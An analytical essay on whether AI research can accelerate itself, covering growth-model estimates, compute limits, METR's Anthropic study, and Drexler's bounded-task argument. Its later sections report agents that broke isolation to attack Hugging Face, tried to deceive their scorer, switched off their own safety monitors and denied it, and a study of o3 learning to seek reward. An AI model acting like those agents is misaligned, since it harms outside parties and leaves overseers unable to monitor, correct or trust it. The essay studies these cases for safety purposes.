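The debate about recursive improvement involves three separate claims: that AI contributes to AI progress, that its contribution is growing, and that progress accelerates even without more people or computing power. Suppose a laboratory's models gain 10 points a year on a capability index. If AI's work accounts for two of those points every year, AI contributes, but its contribution isn't growing. If it accounts for two of those points, then four, then six, its contribution is growing, but progress is still steady. An intelligence explosion would require the yearly gain itself to keep rising, say from 10 points to 12 and then 15, with the same staff and computing power.

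Drexler's claim, as worded, requires only that AI contribute to gains in machine intelligence, so it would be true even if each gain took longer than the one before. OpenAI and Anthropic have already reported evidence of such contributions from their agents. Accelerating progress would make the tendency stronger and leave people less time to respond to it.

### The standard growth model

Most work on this question adapts a model that the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s to explain growth in whole economies. Let *A* be the quality of AI algorithms, measured for example by how little computation they need for a given result, and let *R* be research effort. Then, with a constant *c*:

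growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. If *λ* is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate from the same effort by about 29 percent.

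While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. Once AI systems do all of it, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so *R* grows with *A*. If the two grow in proportion, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if *λ*/*β* is greater than 1.

Here are two examples in which *λ* is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months:

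| | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| *λ*/*β* | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Time for the first two doublings | 11.6 months | 12.7 months |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 15.3 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 45 months | 100 months |

At a constant pace, ten doublings would take 60 months and make the algorithms about 1,000 times as good. In the accelerating case, the doublings would become so short that *A* would reach infinity after about 90 months. That can't happen, because there must be some limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. *β* would therefore have to rise at some point.

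The two cases differ by only about a month after two doublings, so an outside observer could see a year of fast progress and have little idea which case applied.

### Forethought's estimate of the returns

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated the crucial ratio in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They call it the returns to software R&D, or *r*. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

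They illustrate the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes them three months if it needs six papers, which means progress is slowing, but only a month and a half if it needs three. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and so on, and the total never exceeds eight months. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

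Researchers can estimate *r* before automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If effort doubles every two years and software every year, *r* is about 2. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates:

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 |
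| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The first five come from Epoch AI. For the last, Eth and Davidson divided the typical yearly improvement in algorithms for large problems (28 percent) by the yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees (roughly 7 percent). They argued that efficiency data mostly leave out two sources of progress, better post-training and entirely new capabilities, each of which might double the figure. Their best guess for AI software was an *r* of roughly 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of chips stopped growing.

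This range makes an explosion plausible but does not show that it is likely. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the field in the table most relevant to frontier AI, and the uncertainty range for its estimate, 0.8 to 2.4, includes the threshold. The upward adjustments for post-training and new capabilities are judgements. Research effort is also hard to measure, because ideas move between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a design feature that came largely from work on images, so a count of language researchers leaves out some contributors.

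Progress could still be very fast even while slowing. If the first doubling after full automation took a month and *r* were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings would make software about 30 times as good in under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this with the current yearly improvement from software and hardware together. If *r* were 3, the four doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

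These figures leave out duplicated work. If *λ* is 0.6 instead of 1 and *r* is 3, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, instead of 63 percent. The ratio *r* determines whether progress accelerates, and the values of *λ* and *β* determine how sharply.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The estimates of *r* use data from years in which computing power grew quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from running more and larger experiments.

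*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast. Applying the same weights to research effort in the growth model multiplies *λ*/*β* by 0.55. In the accelerating example above, the ratio drops from 1.2 to 0.66, and progress slows down. An explosion with fixed computing power would need an original ratio above 1.8, or above 3 if computing power had a weight of two thirds.

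In this equation more labour always helps somewhat. But labour and computing power may be strong complements, so that beyond some point extra researchers would not help without more chips. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they used unadjusted figures for each company's research computing power, labour appeared able to replace computing power fairly easily. When they adjusted for the growing size of frontier models, which increases the computing power needed for a realistic experiment every year, the two appeared to be complements.

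The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether useful experiments have to be nearly as large as frontier models. If small experiments are enough, better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them. Much of that gain disappears if experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

Forethought lists several ways around the problem. Automated researchers could catch design errors before running an experiment, stop it once the result is clear, and concentrate on work that needs little computation, such as writing better instructions for existing models. They could also extrapolate from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. But predicting how a familiar method will perform at a larger scale is easier than predicting whether a new method will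 keep its advantage. The largest pre-training gains in Gundlach and colleagues' study depended on scale.

Training time is another obstacle. If each generation of AI systems that do research takes months to train, each round of improvement takes at least that long. But a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency improves 30-fold, the laboratory could cut training time to a third and still train a system with ten times as much effective computation.

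An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce. In August 2026, the company restricted work on Astra, then its most capable model, to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but OpenAI reports that work on other models used about 85 percent of the freed chips. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, though this does not show how valuable those experiments were.

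### A ceiling on parallel research

In the standard model, a laboratory with enough researchers can progress at any speed. If *λ* is 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because someone has to find, install and test the improvements, probably over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them test more changes at once, but they would have to build it first.

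His model therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort counts. The ceiling is the amount of effort that current tools, which he calls parallelization technology, can divide, coordinate and recombine, and it rises as those tools improve. AI research has such a ceiling partly because some computations must wait for others, as in Amdahl's law, and partly because researchers have to avoid duplicating work and learn from each other's results. They can't run every possible experiment at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter were a single bit.

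Trammell distinguishes three cases, according to how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, it never gets in the way, and the standard result holds.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress does not keep accelerating.

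Suppose, for example, that *λ* and *β* are both 0.6, and that each doubling of algorithm quality triples research effort because the laboratory can run more AI researchers and each one is more capable.

| Rise in the ceiling per doubling of *A* | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|
| Threefold or more | 0.78 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.87 |
| Twofold | 1.00 |

If the ceiling rose less than twofold, each doubling would take longer than the last. The table applies only if the ceiling already limits research. A laboratory might start well below the ceiling, since AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. Trammell expects replacing human researchers with machines to raise the ceiling greatly, but only once.

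In his model, historical estimates are weaker evidence for an explosion. If algorithm quality has grown more slowly than research effort, there is still no explosion with fixed inputs. If it has grown faster, an explosion also depends on how quickly coordination improves, which hardly anyone has measured. The experiments with teams of agents show that sharing results and assigning roles can raise the limit on what small groups achieve, but they provide little evidence about groups of a million.

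The ceiling applies to the number of researchers, but AI research could accelerate in other ways. Each AI researcher might get better at choosing experiments. Trammell also points out that AI models presumably won't leave to found competing laboratories, and that developers could eventually make teams of models think in more varied ways than human teams do.

Drexler's claim about loose coupling matters because the more loosely coupled research tasks are, the more researchers can work at once, and the more that adding researchers can speed up progress. AI might still improve a field whose tasks are tightly coupled, but adding automated researchers would soon stop helping.

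### Feedback within and between laboratories

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches acceleration in the way epidemiologists approach an outbreak. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other. In the same way, AI progress amplifies itself if an improvement leads to more than enough extra research productivity to offset the growing difficulty of further progress. Burtsev defines a reproduction number:

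*R*_AI = *χ* × *a* / *σ*

Here *a* is the boost that better AI could give to later research, *χ* is the fraction of this boost that survives evaluation and integration into the next system, and *σ* is the rate at which research gets harder. If *a* is three times *σ* and half the boost survives, the reproduction number is 1.5 and improvements build on each other. If only 30 percent survives, the number is 0.9 and their effect dies away. A laboratory could therefore raise this number above 1 by getting better at testing and combining its agents' results, without a more intelligent model. People can also remain in the process, as long as they don't delay too many useful results.

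The delay before an improvement leads to better research limits how fast the extra gain can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the extra gain takes at least about ten months to double, however many chips or researchers the laboratory adds. Halving the delay halves that minimum.

The speed of progress doesn't reliably show whether a loop is self-amplifying. A company that doubles its spending can progress quickly with a reproduction number below 1, while a company whose number has just passed 1 may show no visible change. Burtsev also shows that amplification can be temporary. As a research approach nears its limits, *σ* rises and the reproduction number falls below 1 again, unless someone finds a new approach.

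The loop may also run through several organisations. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 on their own, and each gains 0.3 from the other through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. The combined number is 1.1, so together they can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. An April 2026 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, models automated research as a similar network, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. For instance, better AI might design better chips, which would then speed up AI research.

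This is probably the closest formal counterpart to Drexler's idea of a tropism, because the acceleration belongs to the whole system rather than to any of its members. A study of one company could therefore find no self-sustaining acceleration even if the industry as a whole had it.

### How fast algorithms are improving

Most existing measurements were designed to track progress and are less good at explaining it. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A second study by Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), placed models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, or doubling every 4.6 months.

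These estimates separate better methods from larger training runs, but they do not show who or what produced the better methods. A new training recipe counts as algorithmic progress whether a person thought of it, an agent found it, or a company discovered it by running ten times as many experiments. The difference between the two doubling times is not good evidence of acceleration, because the studies measured progress in different ways.

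The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on the common scale. Epoch AI found that the best models had gained 14 points a year on it since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Models without this training gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI also fitted different curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The acceleration was real, but it seems to have come from one new method, reasoning training, and agents in 2024 were not good enough to have contributed much to it.

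Laboratories have begun to publish another measure, pre-training loss, which describes how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5 in November 2026, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded with his company's. Researchers often convert loss to perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely fragments of text at each step.

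Developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at science and programming. Pachocki proposed that laboratories use loss, among other measurements, to set limits on development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss falls even when a company trains a larger model with unchanged methods, and researchers can't tell from a falling loss curve how much of the progress came from AI's work, people's ideas or added computing power.

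OpenAI's November 2026 report includes its own version of the ECI among the outputs of research, along with lines of code and numbers of experiments. The index is the most useful of the three, since a laboratory can write more code without getting a better model. But like the other two, it doesn't show how much progress is due to AI. OpenAI had reported in September that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, and that its computing power had also grown significantly. To separate the effect of agents from that of chips, OpenAI would need a comparable group of researchers with the same chips but no agents.

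### METR's attempt to attribute the acceleration

METR made the most direct attempt to separate the causes. In 2026 it spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, where it reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline for the previous pace as March 2024 to October 2025.

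If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80 percent of the change, AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast if the causes multiply, or 1.8 times as fast if they add. But the doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. If progress were 1.4 times as fast and AI still accounted for 80 percent of the change, AI alone would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

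Tadepalli argues that METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips account for some of the acceleration. Suppose AI doubles the labour available and the company doubles its experimental computing power to match. Progress then also doubles in Greenblatt's equation, with labour contributing 55 percent of the increase (on a logarithmic scale) and chips 45 percent. Applying that split to METR's figure would reduce AI's share from 80 to 44 percent. Tadepalli also estimates a share below half.

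It is reasonable to also credit AI with the part of Anthropic's progress that came from extra chips, since AI made those chips worth using. But this doesn't support the claim that progress would accelerate on fixed computing power, because there would then be no extra chips.

A pseudonymous writer suggests a different cause in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running discussion thread. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when its speed also roughly doubled. Anthropic may therefore have obtained the same gain from reasoning training, but later. This is partly compatible with METR's view that factors other than AI assistance had probably mattered more in late 2025.

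If Anthropic was catching up, its progress should settle at the new pace. If AI's work is the main cause of the speedup, Anthropic's pace should keep rising as its models improve, and OpenAI should speed up a second time. A few more releases from each company would help distinguish the two explanations better than further analysis of the same data.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger than he had expected, but he learned less from them about the second. A doubling in speed without a shortage of computing power is evidence against the view that a lack of chips would stop progress almost immediately, but a shortage could appear later.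 If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also added chips, the evidence against a shortage is even weaker.

Davidson also argues that, since progress did speed up, anyone who doubts AI's role in the speedup should raise their estimate of how much research effort yields. This is less convincing if reasoning training caused the speedup, because a single very productive idea raises the average return on past research without showing that the next idea will be as good.

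Employees' impressions don't resolve the question. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report from February and concluded that the report's staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that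 Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agrees that their catastrophic risk was low. A company can meet both of Cotra's conditions while adding chips every month, so meeting them would not show that the feedback loop between AI and AI research sustains itself.

Forecasters have nevertheless moved their predictions much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, the one who expected it soonest gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Their new forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate, so it is not independent evidence that progress is accelerating.

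A laboratory could test the stronger claim more directly by giving two groups of agents the same fixed supply of chips and the same task, such as reducing the computation needed to reach a certain pre-training loss. One group would use the newest model and the other the model from a year earlier, which would show how much better the models have become at AI research. The laboratory could then have the older model start from last year's training recipe as well as today's, to see how much harder improvements have become to find. If the gain in research ability consistently exceeded the rise in difficulty over several generations, progress could accelerate without more chips. The test would be expensive because the experiments would have to be large enough to detect ideas that work only at scale. Anthropic proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate their computing power, which would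 at least help outsiders see how much of any acceleration came with extra chips.

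## Whether bounded tasks keep the systems that perform them within bounds

Faster AI research leaves people less time to notice and correct systems that exceed their instructions. Drexler thought that bounded tasks would largely keep systems from doing this. In his view, a system optimised for a limited task gains nothing by seeking resources, survival or greater intelligence for itself, three of the instrumental goals Bostrom lists.

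### From a limited task to a limited system

Drexler develops the argument over several chapters. In order, its steps are:

1. The task has limits in space, time and scope, and the measure of success counts the cost of resources and side effects.
2. Abilities and activities that don't help with the task use up resources.
3. Developers optimise the system strongly against this measure, which removes those abilities and activities.
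4. Gaining resources, surviving and becoming more intelligent are long-term projects, so they bring no net benefit within the task.
5. Therefore the system will not pursue them, and stronger optimisation makes it even less likely to.

Drexler compares this with vehicles. A race car has no room for a crowd of people, and a bus is too slow to break speed records. Similarly, an efficient translation program can't plan a car's route, because the ability would use resources without improving its translations. The program's goal also extends no further than the sentence it is translating, however intelligent the program is. He concludes that the optimised parts of an AI development system will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

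Drexler agrees with the many writers on AI risk who assume that stronger optimisation makes a system more dangerous, when the objective is open-ended and resources cost little. In his example, a system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid. But he calls limited objectives and costs for side effects "natural conditions for AI services". This is a forecast about what developers will do, and the rest of his argument depends on it.

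### Minsky's chess machine with a clock

Minsky's chess machine has a very narrow goal, and a game of chess ends, yet the machine turns all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. It does this because playing "the best possible game" puts no limit on effort, so more machinery is always worth having. Drexler's argument therefore needs tasks to have a time limit and a penalty for using resources, as well as a narrow subject.

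A deadline rules out only those subgoals that would take too long to help. If the machine has to finish its game in three hours, building a chip factory would be useless, because that would take years. Taking over a computer in the next room might still be worthwhile, since it could take a minute and improve every later move.

The same applies to an AI agent doing research. Suppose it has *T* hours for a task and could spend two of them getting access to extra computers that would double its speed. It would then do 2(*T* − 2) hours' worth of work instead of *T*, which is more whenever *T* is greater than four. The agent has no reason to seek the extra computers for a one-hour task, but with them it could do 16 hours' worth of work in a ten-hour task. As agents take on longer tasks, such as the 19-day run on a coding benchmark, more subgoals of this kind become useful.

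Developers can change the calculation by penalising unauthorised access. In the ten-hour task, a penalty equal to seven hours of work would outweigh the six-hour gain. But if developers detect only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 12 hours. Step 1 of the argument therefore requires developers to notice side effects as well as disapprove of them.

### Assignments, training and behaviour

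Three different things can be bounded:

- **The assignment** is bounded if the job itself is a bounded task.
- **The training objective** is bounded if training rewards only a limited kind of work, and charges for resources and side effects.
- **The behaviour** is bounded if the system does only what the assignment allows.

A laboratory could train a small program to do nothing but choose learning rates (how much a network changes at each training step) and leave it running for years. Its training objective would be bounded, though its assignment would not. The laboratory could instead ask a general model to choose a single learning rate. That assignment would be bounded, but the model would still be able to write software, search the internet and persuade people.

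Drexler infers bounded behaviour from a bounded training objective. Evidence that laboratories give models bounded assignments doesn't support his conclusion, because an assignment doesn't change how the model was trained.

Drexler wrote that open-ended learning can produce skills for bounded tasks without producing dangerous goals, and that something like a person's life goals would not naturally emerge from learning "even an unbounded range of bounded tasks". He also suggested using a general system's skills to develop compact systems that lack the knowledge and goals that would make them dangerous. Today's agents test his claim about open-ended learning, because their developers train them on a huge range of tasks and mostly use them directly, without developing compact systems from them first.

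### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents exercises in computer security. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software, and the instructions ruled out other approaches. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which was not part of the exercise.

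The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. One noted that the outside system was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and none tried to alert a person.

METR had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack. An agent could have several.

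| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed, was the main reason for about 60 percent of the agents, and solutions and earlier attempts were for roughly 30 percent. METR did not check these classifications in detail, but the overall pattern is clear enough to count against step 4. The agents sought resources because they expected the resources to help with a bounded task before it ended, as in Minsky's example but on a smaller scale.

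The designers of the exercises estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of the programs, agents could not have used the specified weakness to do what the task required, so many agents had an impossible assignment. An impossible task has a recognisable end that the agent can never reach, so the agent stops only when its budget runs out, and some budgets lasted for days. When honest work cannot succeed, any cheating that might succeed will score better on average. Designers can remove impossible exercises from a test, but researchers often don't know whether what they are attempting is possible.

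The agents had also misunderstood the scoring. They had found a way to work out the correct answers within hours, but believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Much of their later activity was an attempt to get past this check by deception. METR understands that OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

The agents showed little concern for their own survival. Some risked failing their tasks or ending their sessions to learn something that would help the others. One agreed to finish early although it had a very large budget left. The incident therefore supports the worry about resources much more than the worry about self-preservation.

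It also shows how bounded sessions can add up to a longer project. The agent that started the main message board later gave its notes to a new agent with the same exercise and a larger budget. The new agent then directed the work of many others. Drexler had counted on developers keeping task performance separate from accumulated learning, so that each copy of a system would start with no memory of earlier work. The message board gave the agents a shared memory that OpenAI had not intended.

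Drexler discussed such cooperation in a chapter on AI systems that answer questions. He argued that deceptive collusion is fragile when many systems have different knowledge and roles and can't observe most of one another's actions. He thought it was easier when the systems are similar, interact repeatedly and can succeed without everyone's help. Many agents took part in July, but about 95 percent ran on the same internal research model. They had similar exercises, could read one another's messages and did not need the few that refused. The incident fits his analysis fairly well, but it counts against his expectation that developers would naturally use diverse systems. It is usually easiest for developers to run a large project with copies of the best available model.

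METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and could not read all the material. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the agents under investigation, and they found that the model sometimes described misconduct too charitably. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. These problems make the explanation of why the investigated agents acted as they did less certain, but cast little doubt on the scale of the attack.

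### Routine coding jobs

An exercise that asks agents to break into software may encourage behaviour that ordinary work would not. Two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 are a useful comparison because both began with coding tasks inside the company.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts on October 3 while repairing a testing system. Its instructions prohibited it from sending messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports that one agent later denied weakening the monitoring. OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

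OpenAI has not determined whether the agents followed their instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring, and says it has no satisfying explanation. The first possibility alone is a problem for Drexler's argument, because an agent whose only goal is to finish a small repair may disable a safety system if doing so is convenient and carries no penalty. Step 1 excludes such cases by penalizing side effects, but these agents evidently gave little weight to the loss of monitoring. Even if the denial was an honest mistake, it shows that people can't check an agent's conduct just by asking it.

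Longer assignments make such failures more likely. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. A limit stated at the start may therefore have less effect hours later. OpenAI also found that one new model tended to take unwanted actions without permission in pursuit of the user's goal. The company paused internal use of that model and built new tests from the incidents. Improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in later use, which suggests that developers can correct at least part of the problem through training.

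### Learning what the grader rewards

The agents' interest in the scorer raises the question of what reinforcement learning had taught them. Drexler devoted a chapter to arguing that reinforcement learning systems are not agents that seek reward. A reward is a signal that the training procedure uses to adjust a model, and the model need not value it or even represent it. This is correct, but some models may still learn to aim at whatever the grader rewards.

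A model trying to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one trying to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for the difference in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which did not include safety training. The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, and the documents for the other reversed these preferences.

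Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. If a model ignores its grader, changing its beliefs about the grader should make little difference. These are the rates at which the models broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
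| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues used documents because a model that sees a preference stated in its instructions might recognise that it is being tested and behave accordingly.

They also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the later versions had not simply become more likely to accept and follow any document. In a separate experiment, training an open-weight model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

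This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, but it comes mainly from one training run that lacked the safety training a released model would receive. The trend was also stronger on some tests than on others.

Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely more on tracking the grader's preferences, because this strategy scores well in many environments. More varied training could strengthen the effect even without more computation. Suppose, for simplicity, that a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. If every attempt uses the same kind of task, a trick specific to that task can earn a reward 10,000 times. If the developer divides the attempts equally among 100 kinds of task, each specific trick can earn a reward only 100 times, but working out what the grader checks can still help in all 10,000.

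Every task in this example could be bounded, and the model could still learn a strategy that extends across all of them. This is a problem for Drexler's view that broad training on bounded tasks is fairly safe. The strategy is much less ambitious than a human life goal, and a model that seeks a grader's approval might stop once it gets that approval. But Højmark and colleagues warn that if the grader is flawed, such a model will prefer what looks correct to what is correct, and that in the extreme it might try to take control of the grading.

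The July agents' attempts to learn about and deceive their scorer look similar. The connection is only suggestive, because METR did not investigate how training had produced the agents' behaviour, and most of the agents did not run on o3.

### What a defender of Drexler can reply

A defender can say that none of this tests the original argument, because Drexler described systems optimised for one limited task and penalised for every unnecessary ability. OpenAI's agents were general models trained on many tasks. A program that could only search for learning rates would not have been able to attack Hugging Face.

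None of these cases shows an agent trying to raise its own intelligence, which is some support for Drexler. The July agents collected tools, credentials and information, partly to make the whole group more capable, but METR does not report that any tried to improve the model it ran on. However, the investigation covered events only up to July 13, and OpenAI reports that agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems afterwards.

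Unlike an agent in a security exercise, an agent assigned to improve a training method does not need an instrumental reason to make AI more intelligent, because that is already its job. If it seeks reward, the more immediate danger is that it will raise the score without improving the model. The agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment did something like this when they worked out correct labels by watching how their scores changed.

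The defender's first reply is sound, but it means that Drexler's argument doesn't apply to most of the agents that drive recursive improvement today, because laboratories now use general models for most AI research. These agents' limits come from instructions, permissions, budgets and monitoring, and agents overstepped limits of these kinds in 2026.

The argument is still useful advice for developers. They can penalise side effects during training, restrict what each agent can reach, prevent sessions from sharing memories without permission, and use different models to check one another's work. As Drexler suggests, they can also have general models build compact ones for frequent jobs, such as filtering data. The general models would keep the varied work, including diagnosing unexpected failures and choosing experiments. Graders are most likely to make mistakes on this varied work, so it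 would give a model that had learned to please its grader the most opportunity to mislead people.
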